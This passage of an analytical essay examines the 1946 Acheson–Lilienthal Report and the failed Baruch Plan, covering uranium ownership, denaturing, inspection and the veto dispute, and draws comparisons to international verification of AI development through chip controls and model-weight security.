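The board's reasoning about plants is more convincing than its reasoning about inspectors. Civil and military plants were physically similar, and no treaty could change that. But the board was making a prediction when it claimed that no amount of ingenuity could make inspection work, and it supported this mainly with one staffing estimate and its members' experience of large organisations. IAEA inspectors later took on much of the task the board had thought hopeless, checking plants that countries own. The board still called inspection vital, and asked what else would have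 to change before the inspectors' work became small enough to do.

### Ownership as a warning signal

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed changing what counted as a violation. Under a ban with inspection, a uranium mine's legality depends on what happens to the ore. If only an international authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal from the day it opens, whatever its stated purpose. The board called such a mine a "red light". The same would apply to a reactor that made plutonium or a plant that enriched uranium. Other governments could respond before any bomb existed, without having to prove what the owner intended.

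A determined country might still hide a mine or a plant. But it would have to complete many large and unusual projects to turn ore into a useful number of bombs, and the board believed that no country could hide them all.

The rule works only if every bomb-maker needs the same input. The board argued that they all needed uranium, since no other natural substance could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could be turned into an explosive, but only with a fairly substantial amount of uranium to start the process, so the board included thorium in the controls to compensate for any uranium that escaped them. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only under special geological conditions. Neither had much commercial use at the time, so an authority could take them over without disrupting many industries.

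The board also considered fusion, in which light nuclei combine and release energy, as in the sun, but did not expect anyone to manage it on earth in the foreseeable future. The forecast was bad, since the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, but it would not have ruined the plan. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so it still needs uranium or plutonium.

Access was a more serious weakness. The board expected prospectors to find many new deposits, so the Authority would need a permanent right to send geologists back to any region as knowledge improved. It could detect the warning signs of a violation only in countries that let it look for them. Byrnes had made the same objection to Oppenheimer the previous October.

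### Dangerous and safe activities

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* warns that a complete monopoly by the Authority "would be hard to live under" and might in time lose the scheme its public support. So the board separated dangerous activities, which only the Authority could carry out, from safe ones, which countries and their citizens could carry out under licence.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could with small alterations solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making a weapon from that. It classed an activity as safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb. The classification depended on what a plant could do, so it did not require trusting the operator.

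| Activity | Who could do it | The Authority's part |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Owns or leases the deposits and keeps the stocks |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Owns and runs the plants |
| Making and extracting plutonium | The Authority | Owns and runs the plants, and supplies the power they generate |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Does the research itself |
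| Power reactors using treated fuel | Countries and companies | Reviews the design, leases the fuel and visits often |
| Small research reactors | Countries and companies | Approves the design, leases the fuel and visits occasionally |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone | Sets no limits on grounds of safety |

The Authority would keep legal title to the fuel in licensed reactors, so its staff could enter under the terms of the lease. The board hoped they would come mainly as engineers offering advice, since they would learn more by helping the operators with their problems than by only checking on them. The Authority could also choose designs, sites and accounting methods that made diversion easy to spot, and might leave some ore in the ground because it would be too hard to audit.

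The board assigned research on explosives to the Authority for a similar reason. If someone discovered a new route to a bomb, the Authority had to be the first to know. It would then redraw the line between safe and dangerous activities, which the board expected to move in both directions.

The board suggested a court procedure for suspicious sites that the Authority had no right to enter. The Authority would present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country to admit the inspectors. The board acknowledged that this raised many further questions, and it did not discuss what would happen if the country refused.

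Enforcement is the largest gap in the plan. The Authority would give other governments an early and clear warning, but the board left them to decide how to respond, "alone or in concert". It proposed no penalties and did not mention the veto. Baruch addressed both when he turned the report into an American proposal that summer.

### Spreading the plants

In 1946 every large atomic plant in the world was in the United States. The board recognised that other countries could find security only by trusting American intentions or starting secret projects of their own. It proposed that the Authority build plants and keep stockpiles in several countries, so that no country would have many more of them than its rivals.

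Placing plants in several countries was meant to protect against the failure of the Authority. The board did not think the Authority could defend a plant against its host country, and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. The knowledge that other countries had similar plants would provide the protection. A government that seized the plants on its soil would gain no immediate advantage and would reveal its intentions to everyone. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* estimates that such a government would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. During that time, its rivals could take over the plants on their own territory. To lengthen the delay, the Authority would keep stocks of weapons-usable material as small as it reasonably could.

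The need for balance would sometimes conflict with economics. A plutonium plant would generate large amounts of electricity as a by-product, and a country short of coal would want that power more than a country with plenty. The board put security first in choosing the countries, but let each one decide where to put its plant and how to distribute the power. It thought countries might bid against each other for the licensed power stations, which would then go where other sources of energy cost most.

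To create a balance among countries, the Authority would have had to build plants that could make material for bombs in countries that had none, and train people there to run them. If the scheme had collapsed after ten years, several countries would have been a year or so away from a bomb, whereas in 1946 one country had bombs and others had yet to build the plants. The board accepted this risk because it did not believe the American monopoly could last. Anyone who expected the monopoly to last twenty years, as Groves did, had much less reason to accept it.

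### The American handover

The board and Acheson's committee went some way towards setting an order for disclosure, which Bohr had left open. In their covering letter, the committee's members described four points at which the United States would have to disclose information:

- during the talks, enough theory for other governments to judge whether the plan could work
- when the Authority came into existence, most of the remaining scientific knowledge
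- when it was ready to run production plants, the industrial know-how
- at the last stage, when it took up research on explosives, how to build a bomb

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. It seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could work that fast, and thought a slower programme would save negligible time.

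The transfer of physical things would also begin with ore, continue with production plants, and end with explosives. Barnard and colleagues insisted only that the Authority gain control of raw materials first, because everything else depended on that. They left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation because they thought it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work. The United States could keep making bombs after the Authority was set up, and the committee declined to say for how long.

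The schedule protected the United States because the plants would remain on American soil throughout, leaving the country ahead if the scheme broke down at any point. It also made the offer less attractive to the Soviet Union, which would have to open its territory to foreign geologists near the beginning, while the Americans kept their bombs until an unspecified date near the end. The board treated the timetable as a detail that diplomats could settle separately, but it was a large part of what the plan meant for a country without a bomb.

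*Liminal 1946* compares the scheme to a version of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty in which no state is authorised to own nuclear weapons. That describes the board's end goal, but the United States would still have owned them during the transition.

### The mistake about denaturing

The licensed power stations depended on denaturing. Before leasing out plutonium or uranium-235, the Authority would mix it with another isotope of the same element, which would spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. Isotopes of an element have the same chemistry, so to remove the additive a country would need a separation plant like those built at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The board thought it might take two or three years to turn diverted fuel from one power station into a few bombs.

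The public could not check this because the details were secret. Time called the passage on denaturing cryptic but also the "heart & soul" of the report, and noted that scientists outside the project could only guess at the method. Groves gathered a group of project scientists to clear up the confusion. Twelve of them signed a statement, which the State Department published in its press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) on 9 April, less than two weeks after the report itself.

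They were more cautious than the board, although Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas had signed both documents. They agreed that a country starting from nothing would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but a country that already had such a plant would need only months. They also disclosed that in some cases denaturing would make a bomb much less effective but not completely prevent one. They still expected denaturing to be useful as part of a larger system.

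The cases they hinted at turned out to be important. The obvious additive for plutonium is plutonium-240, which forms in any reactor that leaves its fuel in place for a long time. Its nuclei sometimes split on their own and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. In 1962 the United States nevertheless exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of plutonium-240. The government declassified the use of this material in 1977. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?*, notes that the yield was below 20 kilotons and that the specifics are still controversial. How much the test proves depends partly on how much plutonium-240 the bomb contained, but it seriously undermines the idea that a country would have to purify such material before using it.

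Denaturing works much better for uranium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will not explode, and a country has to enrich it again to make a bomb. But some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor, so the used fuel is a possible source of bomb material.

Without reliable denaturing, the board's compromise between monopoly and freedom largely fails. The board had calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant that made the fuel, so countries and companies could have run roughly half of the atomic power industry. If the plutonium leased to them could be used in bombs, their reactors would have counted as dangerous. The Authority would then have had to own those reactors, which was close to the complete monopoly the board had warned against, or send in the large numbers of inspectors the board had tried to avoid.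 There would also have been less warning after a seizure of denatured plutonium.

Contrary to Time's view, the plan did not depend entirely on denaturing. The case for international ownership of mines and enrichment plants did not rely on it. Radioactive tracers were harmless without it, and a small research reactor held too little material to matter much.

### Chips in place of uranium

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy, but compute comes from chips that somebody has to manufacture, house and power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes compute the most practical thing to regulate. Large data centres are easy to detect, officials can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies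 can make the most advanced ones. A government could therefore use chips to see who is training large models, direct computing power towards beneficial work, or enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that careless controls could damage privacy and the economy and put too much power in a few hands.

This is close to the board's argument that the problem had definable boundaries because every bomb needs uranium. But uranium was easier to take over because it had few other uses in 1946, whereas companies use advanced chips for a great deal of ordinary business. Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar comparison, and judge that governments can probably control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. A large store of chips may also belong to a bank or a film studio, so it is not a warning sign in itself, and an inspector would still have to find out what the owner is doing with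 it.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit sketched a way to answer that question. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would use them to check that the declared run produced those snapshots. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train on chips the inspectors did not know about.

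In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied verification under three types of nuclear agreement to assess whether such checks could support a treaty on AI. He concluded that the foreseeable problems in verifying AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed, but only with substantial preparation. Engineers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments would need to set up an incomplete system early, with the authority to fill its gaps quickly if they later wanted a full one.

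In 2025 Baker and four co-authors set out the options in much more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. If the devices worked, they would meet some of the board's objections to inspection, because sensors would not depend on attracting people to careers as inspectors and could be built to report only whether a rule has been broken. But many of these technologies did not yet exist or had not been through serious attempts to break them, so the proposal's main strength, its redundancy, has so far not been shown in practice.

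All of these schemes leave the chips with companies and countries, the arrangement the board rejected for uranium. *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager (2024), considers the board's own alternative, an international monopoly, under which only a single body could develop the most advanced AI. The paper argues that a monopoly might erode national sovereignty but would require less intrusive monitoring than a treaty that permits national development within limits, for the same reason the board gave for mines. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a very large training run was taking place outside the monopoly, not whether it was permitted. The paper also examines a non-proliferation regime and verified limits on development, and says it is too early to tell which of the three is most feasible.

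### How many chips a training run needs

Both kinds of proposal assume that dangerous training will continue to require enough chips to attract notice. The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration, and they do not describe any particular model.

Suppose a training run takes 5×10²⁶ operations. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but does useful work only 40 per cent of the time, so it completes an average of 4×10¹⁴ a second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that is about 3.5×10²¹ operations per chip, so the developer needs about 145,000 chips to finish in that time.

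Now suppose that algorithms improve so that each year the same result takes a third of the operations it took the year before. This is roughly in line with the past. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error.

| Years later | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 100 days |
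|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10²⁶ | about 145,000 |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁶ | about 48,000 |
| 2 | 5.6×10²⁵ | about 16,000 |
| 3 | 1.9×10²⁵ | about 5,400 |
| 4 | 6.2×10²⁴ | about 1,800 |

The table leaves out faster chips, which would reduce the numbers further. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. After two years, about 1,600 chips could finish the job in 1,000 days.

The amount of plutonium a bomb needs does not fall this quickly. Designers have learned to use less, but a chain reaction requires a minimum amount of material, and no advance in theory cuts that minimum by two-thirds every year. Regulators of fissile material can therefore set a limit in kilograms and expect it to stay useful for a long time. If they set a limit of 145,000 chips, on these assumptions they would have to lower it to about 16,000 two years later to catch an equally capable model. Each reduction would bring more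 ordinary businesses under supervision.

The board expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, which is why it wanted the Authority to do research, but it had not planned for a line that moved this fast in one direction. Limits on chips may still be useful for the newest and most capable models, because a developer who can use the better algorithms on 145,000 chips will get further than one with 16,000. They are less useful against a capability that is dangerous in itself, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the number of chips needed to reach it keeps falling.

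### Models that can be copied

Trained models are also harder to account for than the plutonium the Authority would have controlled, because they can be copied. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the owner's accounts no longer balance, but someone who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place. Even an inspector who correctly counted every chip in the world could not tell how many copies of a model existed. No authority can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.

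The board planned to spread plants among countries. A government that seized a plutonium plant would have revealed its intentions a year or more before it had enough bombs to affect a war. A government that hosted an international AI laboratory might not have to seize anything, because its agents could secretly copy the weights and it would not need to build a factory. Even an open seizure would give little warning if the weights were already on site, because the government could start running the model almost at once on the chips that had trained it.

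Control over chips would still limit the scale on which a thief could use stolen weights, because running one copy of a model takes relatively few chips but running millions takes a great many. An authority for AI would also have to guard the weight files, with a level of computer security that the board of 1946 never had to consider for uranium.

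## The Baruch Plan and its failure at the United Nations

On 14 June 1946, at the first meeting of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control. He kept much of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, including its Atomic Development Authority, but added severe penalties that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months. In December the commission backed the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect. Some campaigners for an AI treaty now name their proposals after Baruch.

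### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman needed a negotiator whom Congress would trust. At the end of 1945, Byrnes had kept several powerful and sceptical members of Congress out of his atomic diplomacy, and they had worked against him as a result. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Truman turned to Baruch in March 1946 largely because Congress and conservatives in general found him acceptable.

Truman let Baruch decide policy as well as present it. This undercut the State Department, whose consultants had just written a detailed plan. Baruch chose advisers from among his friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy, although the State Department objected and tried to appoint its own board. Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch.

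Baruch said he would not be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and Truman later put much of his behaviour down to a need for public recognition. Historians have suggested other reasons for his changes to the report, such as protecting the United States in case the Soviet Union broke its word, or keeping private companies in the atomic industry. The historian Shane Maddock considers the plan an obvious propaganda ploy. Baruch's speech fits the protective motive well, since he said that a country needed more than words before it gave up "any winning weapons", but he could also have said this if he wanted the Soviets to refuse.

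### What Baruch changed

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left governments to decide what to do about a country that broke the rules. Baruch put punishment at the centre of his plan. In the text of his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the treaty fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one
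- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

Baruch suggested that courts could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe think the "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" he proposed could have included an atomic attack on the offending country.

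Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could break the treaty and then use its veto to protect itself. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in such cases, but only for atomic matters. He argued that there would be no time for long debate. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch also reduced the role of the Authority. The consultants had wanted it to own or lease all uranium mines, but Baruch proposed that it own or manage only activities that might endanger world security, and license or inspect the rest. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as handing mining and refining to private industry, but Baruch's speech is vaguer. He said the Authority would bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", with the form of control depending on the deposit, and would interfere as little as possible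 with existing private and state arrangements.

If private companies had run some of the mines, a mine outside the Authority's control would no longer have been a clear warning sign, and inspectors would again have had to trace the ore.

The change in timing mattered most to the Soviet Union. Baruch said one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a demand to survey Soviet resources first, with nothing in return. Baruch's wording covered every country, but the Americans had less to lose from a survey. In December 1945 Groves had claimed that the Anglo-American ore trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output, so a survey would mainly have revealed Soviet deposits to Washington. It might also have exposed the trust, which was still secret.

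In return, Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and see that the Authority received full information on how to produce atomic energy. It would do all three only once a control system was working and punishments were in place, and he did not say when that might be. Until other governments had ratified the treaty, he would disclose only enough for them to understand the plan.

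### Gromyko's counterproposal

Gromyko replied on 19 June with a three-page draft treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries that signed it would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and to destroy any they had within three months of its taking effect. They would treat violations as a crime against humanity. They would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties, according to a newspaper report of the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

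Gromyko also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of atomic information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement. The veto would apply to both. He argued, much as Truman had in October, that no country could keep the secret of atomic energy for ever.

Enforcement was the weakest part of the Soviet proposal. That summer, Gromyko defended the principle of sovereignty, under which each country would punish violators within its own borders (Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*). This might have stopped a private company from making a bomb, but a government secretly making one would have had to prosecute itself. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier weapons bans that had failed. He said that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, and that all the major powers had kept researching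 them.

The American delegation could not accept the Soviet plan but did not want to reject it openly so early in the talks, so Baruch's team told reporters anonymously that it was unacceptable. Historians believe that the Soviet government expected this and proposed the plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

Gromyko's terms were one-sided, since only the United States had bombs to destroy. But they focused on weapons and largely left raw materials and research alone. The United States could have kept Oak Ridge, Hanford and the people who ran them, so it could have made new bombs long before the Soviet Union made its first. Its main difficulty would have been detecting that the Soviet Union was building one.

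### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, criticized Baruch's order of events in a long letter to Truman on 23 July. Truman wrote in a note that he had asked for the letter (Truman Library, 1946). The Commerce Department published it in September because it seemed likely to leak (Papers Past, *Wallace Again*).

Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had progressed or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union "to reveal her only two cards immediately", and would decide after seeing them whether to continue the game.

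The table sets out this argument. Baruch left the stages to be settled in the Authority's charter, so the table's order of stages after the survey comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

| Point reached | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold | If the scheme collapsed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ratification | Bombs, plants, know-how and bases | Secrecy about its ore and its research | Both sides would be roughly where they started |
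| After the survey of ore | The same, with bomb-making still under way | Any work it had managed to hide from foreign experts | The Americans would know where the Soviet ore was and still have their bombs |
| After the Authority took over the plants | Bombs, and the Authority's plants on American soil | Perhaps some new Authority plants on its own soil | The Soviets could seize their plants but might need a year to make a bomb |
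| After control took full effect | No bombs, but long experience of making them | No bombs, and less experience | Both sides would have to start making bombs, and the Americans would probably be faster |

If the scheme had collapsed after the survey, the Soviet Union would have been worse off than at the start, while the United States would have lost little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have walked away when it had learned the most and given up the least. The Soviets would have had to stay in until the last stage to get what they wanted, an end to the American bomb.

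Delay would also have helped the Americans. They had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. If the early stages had lasted until 1948, the United States could have withdrawn from the scheme with about seven times as many bombs as it had when the commission voted.

Wallace overlooked that the Americans also had a secret to protect, which was how few bombs they had. Even Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the size of the stockpile in 1947. If Stalin had found out, he would have had less reason to fear the bomb in a crisis. Still, the Americans had much less to lose from openness than the Soviets did.

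Baruch could reply that any other order of steps would have put the risk on the United States, which under Gromyko's plan would have given up its bombs before any inspections began. Each side could show that the other's plan was unfair, which made the argument hard to settle.

A smaller first step might have helped. In November 1945, Bush and Groves had suggested storing new fissile material as metal bars instead of putting it into bombs, but Baruch offered nothing of this kind for the early stages. Soviet critics noticed at once, and *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process.

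### The argument over the veto

Wallace also criticised Baruch's position on the veto. He pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council could not stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann similarly thought that if a great power began making bombs in defiance of the treaty, cooperation at the United Nations would already be over.

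This argument is persuasive about a violation by a great power, the case everyone had in mind. But abolishing the veto would have let a majority of the council authorise an attack in the name of the United Nations. The United States and its friends had that majority, so Soviet officials could see the proposal as a way for their rivals to punish them legally. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control body to be in practice "probably… American".

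Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. So the two delegations spent much of the summer arguing over a clause that would have had little effect on whether anyone could stop a violator by force.

### Molotov's offer of inspection

In the autumn Soviet diplomats softened their position, at least on paper. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the change using Stalin's files. On 12 October Skobeltsyn wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, that the Soviet case looked weak because the Soviet side seemed to oppose any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a way to keep the American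 monopoly, and warned that other countries might find atomic bombs of their own "and perhaps something else".

American officials had expected a milder speech from Molotov, who had sounded friendly on arriving in New York. They complained that he still had nothing to say about inspection. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council's system. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that atomic inspection be kept separate from the inspection of ordinary arms, which he thought would be temporary.

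This could have been an opening, because Stalin had accepted the word "inspection", which Gromyko's June plan had largely avoided. But Molotov did not specify what inspectors could see or who could send them, and a body within the Security Council's system would probably have been subject to the veto. Holloway warns that the cables show careful attention to the Soviet position but do not show that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Skobeltsyn had recommended the change because the existing position looked bad.

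### The December vote

On 5 December Baruch gave the commission proposals for its first report, which was due by the end of the year. The commission adopted the report on 30 December with ten votes in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway places it in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and UN records support him. The commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) lists twelve members, the eleven countries on the council and Canada. With only eleven members, the council could not have produced ten votes and two abstentions. An American chronology that ICAAD has put online also places the vote in the commission, though it leaves out Poland's abstention.

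The commission decided by majority vote, so the Soviet Union had no veto there and its abstention did not stop the report. The Soviet Union could still veto action on the report in the Security Council. In March 1947 the council only asked the commission for a second report.

The ten countries were also less united than the vote suggests. On the day of the vote, the chairman of the commission's working committee, Manuel Sandoval Vallarta of Mexico, reported that members still disagreed about the veto. Under one disputed passage, nobody who broke the treaty could escape punishment "by veto or otherwise". In another, Mexico wanted to stop governments from using a veto to obstruct inspections. The Soviet delegate had stayed out of the discussion, so the disagreement must have involved other countries. The Polish delegate saw no point in a report until the permanent members agreed on the principles.

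The adopted text called for a strong and comprehensive control system under a treaty that every UN member could join on equal terms, according to a translated Soviet telegram at the Wilson Center (1946). Gromyko again asked for an early ban on atomic weapons. The report said a ban should be part of the wider control treaty, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. After six months, the two sides still disagreed about whether a weapons ban or inspections should come first.

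### Inspection and the fear of attack

Even with a better timetable, the problem of what inspectors might learn would have remained. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed the general argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), on which Zaidi and Dafoe draw. Inspectors must see enough to be sure a country is not cheating, but what they see may also help a rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

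In 1946 there may have been no level of inspection that could find a secret bomb project without exposing the Soviet Union to attack. A bomb project could be anywhere in a very large and closed country, so the Americans would have wanted wide access. But the Soviet Union's best protection was that its enemies did not know where its plants were. American war planners had great difficulty choosing Soviet targets in the late 1940s because they had so little information, and inspectors searching for hidden plants would have given them the locations they lacked.

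The Soviets had some reason to worry. American generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman's government never adopted such a policy, and for much of the period it had too few bombs and too little intelligence to carry one out. But Stalin could not assume this would last, and inspections would have supplied some of the missing intelligence.

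Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have satisfied Washington without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. International ownership of the dangerous plants would not have avoided the problem, because the Authority's geologists would have travelled all over the Soviet Union looking for ore and seen much else along the way.

### What Stalin and the Americans wanted

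Even a safe form of inspection would have failed if either government preferred to have the bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945. Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, recalled forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Historians have also found little sign that Stalin feared an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with larger armies, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country.

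Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have had much less evidence about the Soviet side than the American one. It is fairly clear that Stalin wanted a bomb in 1946. It is less clear from the records what he would have done if the Americans had offered to give up their bombs early, because they never made that offer.

American support was also weak. Many officials liked the idea of international control but would not concede much to get it. They expected the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly for years and to stay ahead after that. They also thought it needed the bomb to defend Europe against the much larger Soviet army. Baruch and his advisers regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a more generous one. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement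 and was negotiating only for propaganda.

Events helped turn Americans against cooperation with the Soviet Union. In February 1946 the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, which argued that the Soviet Union was expansionist by nature and advised against cooperation. The spy scare broke the same month. In March the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and its later pressure on Turkey worried Truman further. By 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to leave the talks, and he met with Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to tell him so.

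### Could an earlier approach have succeeded?

The strongest argument for approaching the Soviets earlier is that circumstances had changed so much by June 1946. If Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice in 1944, he would have spoken to Stalin while they were still allies and a year before the Soviet crash programme. Neither country would have had to give up a weapon, so there would have been no quarrel over who disarmed first. The Soviets would also have had fewer atomic plants to hide.

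Zaidi and Dafoe unintentionally provide some support for this case. They list equal military power among the circumstances that might have allowed an agreement, because a balanced bargain would have been easier to find. In 1944 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had atomic weapons, so they were closer to equal in this respect than they would be for several years. American officials also had not settled their views. Stimson changed his mind several times in 1944 and 1945 about what to ask of the Soviets.

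There are strong objections to a freeze in 1944. It would have preserved the American lead, since the United States had a large project and the Soviet Union a small one. Stalin knew about the American project from his spies, and American officials had known of Soviet atomic espionage since 1943, which damaged trust. Stalin was no more willing to accept foreign inspectors during the war than after it, and nobody had yet worked out how inspection would operate. Roosevelt would also have had to explain to Congress why he had told the Soviets about a secret weapon during a war.

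Approaching the Soviet Union in 1944 might well have led to better talks. Governments could have agreed to study control together before each had a plan to defend, and Stalin might have seen less need for a crash programme if the bomb had not come as a demonstration of American power. Such talks would have been much less likely to produce a working system of inspection.

Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Inspection would still have seemed dangerous to the Soviets under a fairer timetable, and better-informed officials in Washington would still have had to deal with Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who were far more worried about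 an arms race.

They say, however, that the causes were connected, and that the difficulty of designing a fair and safe system contributed to both the muddle in Washington and the lack of support in both countries. If so, there were fewer separate causes than the list suggests, and solving the inspection problem might have weakened several at once. Stalin's wish for a bomb still seems largely independent of the inspection problem, since he wanted one as soon as he saw what it did for American power, before anyone had offered him a plan.

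### Lessons for AI from Zaidi and Dafoe

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study partly to help people who might one day negotiate over AI. They find it remarkable that international control got as far as it did. A plan that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, because the new weapon was alarming and the war had discredited ordinary politics. People who want strict control of AI therefore should not rule out that governments will consider it.

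AI negotiators should have a plan ready. Secrecy kept most people from thinking about atomic control before August 1945, and the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants then wrote their report in under eight weeks. The report relied partly on a mistaken hope that uranium and plutonium could be denatured, or made unusable in bombs. Similar haste over AI might lead negotiators to rely on a monitoring device that nobody has tested properly.

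Zaidi and Dafoe also recommend building a broad coalition that includes realists, by which they mean people who judge policy by its effect on national power. Realists were a minority among supporters of international control, but they held important posts, and they were the first to withdraw their support. Baruch, for example, made the plan acceptable to Congress but gave up on it when the Soviets did not accept his terms. A coalition for an AI treaty would face the same difficulty if its most powerful members insisted on an agreement that kept their country ahead.

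In January 1946 American planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Because of secrecy, even the officers preparing for atomic war could not find out how many weapons they had, so diplomats had little chance of judging what the weapons were worth in a negotiation. Governments could make similar mistakes about AI if they depend on a few companies or officials to tell them what the most capable models can do.

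They want technical experts to have a central role but to learn more about politics, since the atomic scientists had no good response when Truman appointed Baruch. They also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office and have less to lose. Stimson made his proposal in his last weeks as Secretary of War, and Byrnes set up Acheson's committee after losing influence with Truman.

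This advice is sensible, but much of it concerns how governments make policy, and Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better policymaking would have saved the negotiations in 1946. It is more useful where the underlying conflict is less severe. For AI, the severity of that conflict depends a good deal on inspection. Nobody in 1946 could offer Stalin inspections that kept Soviet targets secret, but if engineers can build the monitoring devices that some researchers have proposed for chips, a country could accept inspection without giving its rivals a list of targets or a copy of its models.

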